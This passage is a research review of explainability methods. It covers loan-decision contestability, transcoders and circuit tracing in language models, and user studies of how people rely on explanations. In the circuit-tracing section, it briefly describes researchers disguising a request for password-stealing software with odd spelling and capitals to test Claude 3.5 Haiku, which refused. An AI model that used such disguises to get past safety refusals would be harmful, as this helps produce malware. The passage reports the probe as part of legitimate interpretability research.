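Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have rights to this evidence under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about credit scores. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that if a loan officer has the final say, the applicant also needs to understand how the officer used the model's recommendation. Lenders could object that training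 extra models is expensive and that queries might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender that can't support a challenge perhaps should not automate the decision.

Their proposal assumes that both sides want the correct decision. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. A lender that trains the 100 models itself could favour models that agree with the refusal. Queries are harder to slant because the applicant chooses the inputs and the answers come from the black box instead of a proxy. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 0.42, the Shapley values suggested that the applicant had to deal with both the debts and the late payments. Two queries would have shown that dealing with either one was enough, if the lender answered them with the same model that had refused the loan.

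## Proxies for the inside of a language model

A proxy that matches a black box's outputs can still rely on the wrong inputs, because its training doesn't depend on how the black box reaches them. Researchers with access to a network's activations can train a proxy on the harder task of reproducing what each layer computes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses thousands of neurons to transform the information at each position in the text.

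### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual explanation for neurons that take part in many unrelated computations is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each one over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a long learned list:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

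Researchers call these directions features. (Here the word means units inside the model, not inputs such as income.) Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The second term pushes most of the strengths $z_j$ to zero. At the word "mortgage", the only features left might be a strong "home loans" feature and a weak "formal tone" feature. As with Steerling's unknown concepts, people have to name each feature afterwards. They do this by reading the texts that activate it.

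An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not what the next layer does with it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this computation is hard to trace because each autoencoder feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder imitates the computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few units are active at once. It is a proxy like a decision tree fitted to the lender's network, but it stands in for only one layer.

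*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an autoencoder on a test model whose true features are known. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, and the autoencoder's had 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match.

### From transcoders to a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build a proxy for most of a language model's computation. They work at Anthropic, and they applied the method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It has five steps:

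1. Record the inputs and outputs of every MLP on a large body of text, and train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs.
2. Substitute the transcoder for all the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. Choose one prompt. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Drop the least influential ones and draw the rest as an attribution graph.
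5. Suppress or strengthen some of these features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ their weights for layer $\ell$. This shortens the graphs. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer.

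The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, but its error was higher, at 21.7%.

After step 2, the 18-layer replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, since a mistake in an early layer gives later layers inputs unlike those in the transcoder's training data. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the paper's own narrow set of tasks.

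### An attribution graph for 36 + 59

The error terms in step 3 make the model's output exactly right for the chosen prompt. Fixing the attention patterns, together with the factors that rescale activations between layers, makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a later feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the arrow between them in the graph has the strength

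$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The arrows into a feature, including those from the prompt's tokens and from error terms, add up to its total input. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

When Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph shows several paths working in parallel. One path handles the last digits, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that promotes answers ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and together the paths produce 95.

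Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of features in the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. This still matched the size estimate, but the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

Researchers cannot test an input-output proxy this way. The lender can compare a decision tree's outputs with the network's, but the tree's questions need not correspond to anything inside the network that an engineer could switch off. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an attribution graph, too, is first an explanation of the substitute. But researchers check the graph by intervening in the original model, and a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that do not occur. According to Neuronpedia,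 a platform for interpretability research, several other groups have rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the findings.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects diverged further with every layer, especially in size. The case studies were also fairly lenient tests, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

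### How much of the computation is error

The exact match after step 3 is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong, much as the residual does in Steerling. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on error terms. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without involving an error term.

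*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averages both scores over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports approximate scores for two small open models. The figures from Ameisen and colleagues are for a single example prompt.

| Source | Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
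| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | One per layer | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | The paper's own method | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| *CLT-Forge* | Cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, error terms supply only about 10% of the inputs, but about 40% of the influence on the output passes through at least one of them, because small gaps add up along a path. If a tenth of the input at each step were error, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence would be free of error after five steps.

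Error terms can hide almost all of a model's computation on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with odd spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### Attention and the naming of features

The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces this choice to a feature that marks the tokens after "(B)" as the correct answer, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that step depends on which tokens the heads attend to.

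Features can also be narrower than the concepts people want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several features for different contexts. Larger transcoders split concepts more finely, so reducing the error can make the features harder to use. The researchers group similar features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

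Naming features is unreliable even for arithmetic, where people can check every case. The team mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5 when they looked only at examples of text. They expect these mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

### Circuits that skip a step

A proxy can match every layer's output without following the same steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function, in which case it would make large errors on new kinds of input.

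*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how a proxy's steps can differ from the network's. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer, because its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Someone reading the resulting graph would conclude that the network computes the answer in one step instead of two.

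The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output weights. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a vector of length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer with strength 1, have lengths that add up to 4. Penalizing each layer's weights separately would remove this advantage. The researchers had not tried this, but a commenter on their longer write-up on LessWrong, an online forum, had tested a similar change on another model and saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers.

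Real models provide suggestive evidence too. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained for each layer showed no such pattern. The two types also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, continues the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, but the per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This is good evidence that the model uses such features, but nobody knows its full computation, so the per-layer graph could be wrong in other respects.

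### Transcoders compared with ordinary neurons

Per-layer transcoders may add less than researchers had assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 of them on open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, roughly half of all feature activity came from features whose input and output weights nearly matched those of a single neuron in the original model.

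Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a simpler replacement by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. On its own, it did worse than transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found with neurons. With a trained linear correction added to each layer's output, it matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, but it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Part of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on what the model writes.

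The other features were less stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two transcoders with 32,000 features each had about 9,800 features in common, and most of those corresponded to neurons. Two with a million features each had only about 22,000 in common, or 2%. An auditor who names one of the other 98% may be describing a feature that exists only because of that transcoder's random starting values.

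Transcoders do capture some things that neurons miss. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best-matching neuron did so for almost none. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. They only briefly examined cross-layer transcoders, so their results are weaker evidence about Anthropic's graphs.

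### Explanations as surrogates to be tested

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which regards every explanation as a surrogate model, also gives a way to score one. The person explaining has to choose a distribution $\mu$ of questions, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation $e$ minimises

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

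where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts. A high minimum means that no admissible explanation fits. If several incompatible explanations reach the minimum, the paper argues that researchers should report all of them.

Suppose two units in the lender's network, A and B, both become active when debts are too high, and the network refuses the loan if either is active. An explanation that uses only A reproduces every decision, and so does one that uses only B. Deleting A changes nothing, because B still triggers the refusals. But forcing A on for an applicant with low debts causes a refusal, which the explanation based on B does not predict. Adding interventions to the questions therefore shows that both units matter. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the candidate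 explanations.

The paper also proposes a statistical test against networks with random weights. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and counts how many yield an explanation that scores at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

If 7 of 100 copies do so, $p = 8/101$, or about 0.08, and the finding is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

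The paper's experiments apply this test only to linear probes. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but did not differ significantly from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in each word's representation and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights.

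Running the test on attribution graphs would take a lot of computation, because each random copy would need its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor. With 20 random copies, the fewest that allow a $p$ below 0.05, training would take about 4,200 hours.

Another control randomises part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the directions at random values in one version and the weights that determine when each feature is active in another, and trained the rest as usual. In a third version, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. On activations from real language models, these baselines scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders.

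| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability rating | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores show that a good result on these standard measures doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The baselines also learned from real activations, so the scores don't show that trained features are meaningless. Even in the third version, the learned part of a direction could be up to three-quarters as large as the random part.

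Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, so they could count how many were recovered. When the features differed realistically in how often they occurred, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

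## How people perform with each kind of explanation

Researchers can calculate a proxy's fidelity, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, or the number of rules in a list without showing anyone an explanation. These figures don't measure whether a loan officer who reads the explanation will make better decisions.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

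| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | Real work, or part of it | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict whether the model will refuse an applicant |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure | A program counts the conditions in each rule |

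Experiments with experts test the system on the work it is meant to support, so success is strong evidence, but only about that kind of work. These experiments are also slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write, because a colleague's note might help the officer just as much.

Experiments with lay people are cheaper and can be larger. They suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change to get a different output (counterfactual simulation).

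A measure that involves no people is useful once earlier experiments have shown that it reflects something people can do. A shorter rule list is an improvement for officers only if they work better with shorter lists. Fidelity scores belong at this level, and so does the normalised simulatability gain, because the readers in that test were language models. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard the links between the levels as open problems.

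Experiments also differ in whether they measure how much an officer likes an explanation, how well the officer can predict the model's output from it, or how good the officer's decisions are with it. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. To make better decisions, the officer has to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

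An explanation can improve decisions and increase over-reliance at the same time. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 applicants, and an officer who sometimes overrules it for poor reasons is right on 75. An explanation that persuades the officer never to overrule the model will raise the number of correct decisions to 80, but the officer will then accept all 20 of the model's mistakes.

### DARPA's user studies

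DARPA planned to measure all of this. Gunning and Aha list users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system (including whether they could predict it), their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Each team was to compare four conditions:

1. People use the explainable system without seeing its explanations.
2. People use the same system and see an explanation of every decision.
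3. People see only part of each explanation.
4. People use a leading system that was not designed to explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing the second with the fourth also measures the effect of any accuracy the developers gave up to make the system explainable.

The teams were originally meant to finish by testing their systems on one of two common problems, one in data analysis and one in controlling autonomous systems. The programme's managers decided it would be more valuable to try many approaches in many fields, so the teams ran separate studies. About 12,700 people took part. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

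The tests did not produce a ranking of the three strategies. If one team's explanations helped analysts label videos and another's did not help pilots direct drones, the difference could come from the strategy, the task or the people. The evaluators scored the studies on a common scale, but the scores rated the design of each study, such as its choice of participants and its analysis, rather than how well the explanations worked.

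Some teams also combined strategies. Gunning and Aha describe one, led by the company Charles River Analytics, that looked for named concepts inside a network and then built a causal model of how those concepts affected the network's output. Even if that system had clearly succeeded, its results would not have shown whether the success came from examining the network directly or from the causal model.

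### Readable models and apartment prices

The largest experiments on readable models isolate the effect of seeing how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the main design, the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

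In the first experiment, each of 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best, but they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it.

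The researchers also included two apartments that the model would overprice because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw a black box. For a real apartment with two bathrooms and one bedroom, people with any version of the model made larger errors than people with no model, and those who saw the weights made the largest.

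A second experiment with prices typical of the whole country gave nearly the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layouts, and that guessing the model's prediction had fixed a high number in their minds. In a fourth experiment, they stopped asking participants to guess the prediction and showed half of them a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse, as before, but with it there was no significant difference.

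The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction $m$, from a first estimate $u_1$ to a final one $u_2$:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model as for the eight-feature black box. Describing the black box as a human expert did not change the weight either.

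These results are good evidence that a person can understand a model without using it better. But they come from lay people using linear models, and a loan officer who works with the same scoring system for years may learn where it goes wrong. Readable models can still be useful to auditors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's weights to find apartments it would get wrong, and a regulator would do the same with a scoring system. For loan officers, the results suggest flagging unusual cases, asking for the officer's own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the weights until the officer asks to see them.

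### Predicting a model with LIME, anchors and prototypes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of models that are too complex to read. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

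The study compared five kinds of explanation. Two of them, LIME and anchors, are local proxies. The prototype explanations came from a separate network that classifies each case by its most similar stored example. A "decision boundary" explanation showed a series of small edits that would flip the model's answer. The fifth kind combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The researchers made sure the model was wrong on half of the cases, so that students could not succeed by giving the true answer.

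The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
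| All combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and both are imprecise. The 95% interval for LIME on the income data runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance on average, so this is weak support for LIME and prototypes. The study is also too small to show that the other methods don't work.

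An explanation can leave out information that people need to predict a model's output. In one failure, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and other words also changed. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help the students predict that the model would now rate the review as negative.

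The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. On the income data, the combined explanations averaged 5.1, second only to LIME, although they hardly improved predictions. On the film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A lender that chose the explanation its officers rated clearest could therefore pick one that doesn't help them predict the model's answers.

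### Prototype networks and heatmaps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of explanations for image models, each with 50 people on Mechanical Turk. The studies compared four methods, mainly on photographs of birds. Grad-CAM is a form of direct examination that produces a heatmap of a trained network. The other three are networks designed to be readable. BagNet adds up the evidence from small patches of the image, ProtoPNet compares patches with stored prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

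In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct species. The researchers hid the species' names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Right choice among four, when the model was right |
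|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but their study had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because participants weren't shown names and would have had nothing else to judge. The figures therefore don't show how much of the misplaced belief the explanations caused.

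Guessing in the second task would be right 25% of the time, so people learned something from most of the explanations. But they learned little when the model was wrong, which is when it mattered most. In those cases, they chose the right species 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

People can also struggle to interpret models that were designed to be interpretable. BagNet always predicts the species whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so people should be able to tell what it predicted by comparing the four heatmaps. Participants identified its prediction for 50.4% of the images it classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong. For ProtoTree, people's ratings of how similar two patches were had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's own scores.

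A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, and ProtoTree has 511 decision points. People in pilot studies found ProtoTree overwhelming, so the final version of the study asked them to make only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and grouping the prototypes by species departs from how prototype networks classify images. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The first objection is fair, but few people could have followed the full explanations.

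Participants still preferred to have explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would use it for a low-risk purpose, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Relying on a language model's reasons

Language models write explanations that anyone can read, which makes over-reliance a greater concern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered twelve two-choice factual questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. Participants saw answers from an invented model called Theta, some right and some wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation and links to sources. The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend and had it write the explanations. The experiment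 therefore tests how people respond to convincing reasons, whether or not those reasons reflect how a model reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because the wrong answers to the chosen questions sounded more plausible than the right ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time.

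Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. They raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when the model's answer was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. Sources alone raised accuracy by 6.2 points when the answer was right and 10.0 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise their accuracy by 9.4 points on average and sources by 6.6. People would then answer more questions correctly with explanations than with sources alone, but would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

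People could not tell from the quality of the argument which answers to doubt. They rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, adding an explanation lowered the share who said they were likely to ask one from 65.3% to 27.6%.

People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. One contradictory explanation included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. This result supports the idea that users can examine a model's reasons as arguments, but only three of the twelve explanations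 for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The researchers also did not choose which explanations would be contradictory, so other differences between the questions could have contributed to the result.

### The most an explanation could add

An explanation may fail because it is poor or because there was little left for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these cases by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Let $u(a,s)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the truth is $s$. Someone who makes perfect use of the information $x$ in each file earns on average

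$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid x\big]\Big]$$

Someone who ignores the files and always takes the best single action earns $R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$. The difference $R_X - R_\varnothing$ is the most anyone can gain by telling the cases apart.

An explanation would not help an ideal decision-maker. The model calculates its output from the file, and the explanation comes from the file and the output, so it contains no information that a perfect reader of the file would lack. It can only help people who have missed something, for example by drawing an officer's attention to overlooked debts.

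Suppose 80% of applicants would repay, so a lender that approves everyone is right 80% of the time, and perfect use of the files would raise this to 88%. If officers' decisions without explanations already contain enough information to be right 86% of the time, explanations can add at most two percentage points. A lender could calculate this limit before paying for a study of explanations. The limit changes if officers also interview applicants, because they know things that are not in the files.

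Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments in which people had help from a model. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Heatmap of influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake reviews | Similar examples | +8 | 4 to 11 |
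| Fake reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Positive book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | |
| Positive beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reader could have gained from the text. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and nearly all the explanations for that task added almost no information to their decisions. Even explanations written by experts had no measurable effect.

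However, the random heatmap produced about two-thirds of the gain from the real one, and the intervals overlap, even though randomly highlighted words give no clue about whether a review is fake. Perhaps any highlighting made people take the model's prediction more seriously, which would help if the model was better than they were at the task. The calculation sets an upper limit on the benefit, but it can't show that people benefited from the content of an explanation. To show that, a test must compare the explanation with a meaningless one, as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

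The limits are also estimates. Since no two reviews are the same, Guo and colleagues had to group similar ones before calculating how well an ideal reader could do. For the fake reviews, they also had to recreate the explanations, because the original data did not include them. They say their method would have predicted the failure on positive reviews, but they applied it after the results were known.

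They also tried the method on sparse autoencoders, with a language model in place of human auditors. The auditor had to decide whether a small model had been trained on toxic comments, using the model's text and descriptions of its most important features. The top three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the auditor left much of it unused. Its accuracy improved by only two points with three features and by four points with five.

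### How often researchers test explanations on people

Such experiments are rare in machine learning. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study.

These figures come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88%, so the 11% figure is approximate. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

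They then surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 11.8% had run a user study. Almost a quarter had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

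About three-quarters of them nevertheless said that explanations had helped moderately or a great deal. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Some of the benefit may be real, since more than half had used explanations to find faults in a model, and a developer can confirm a suspected fault by testing the model. Enhancing trust was a slightly more common aim, but developers have no similar way to check whether a user's trust is misplaced.
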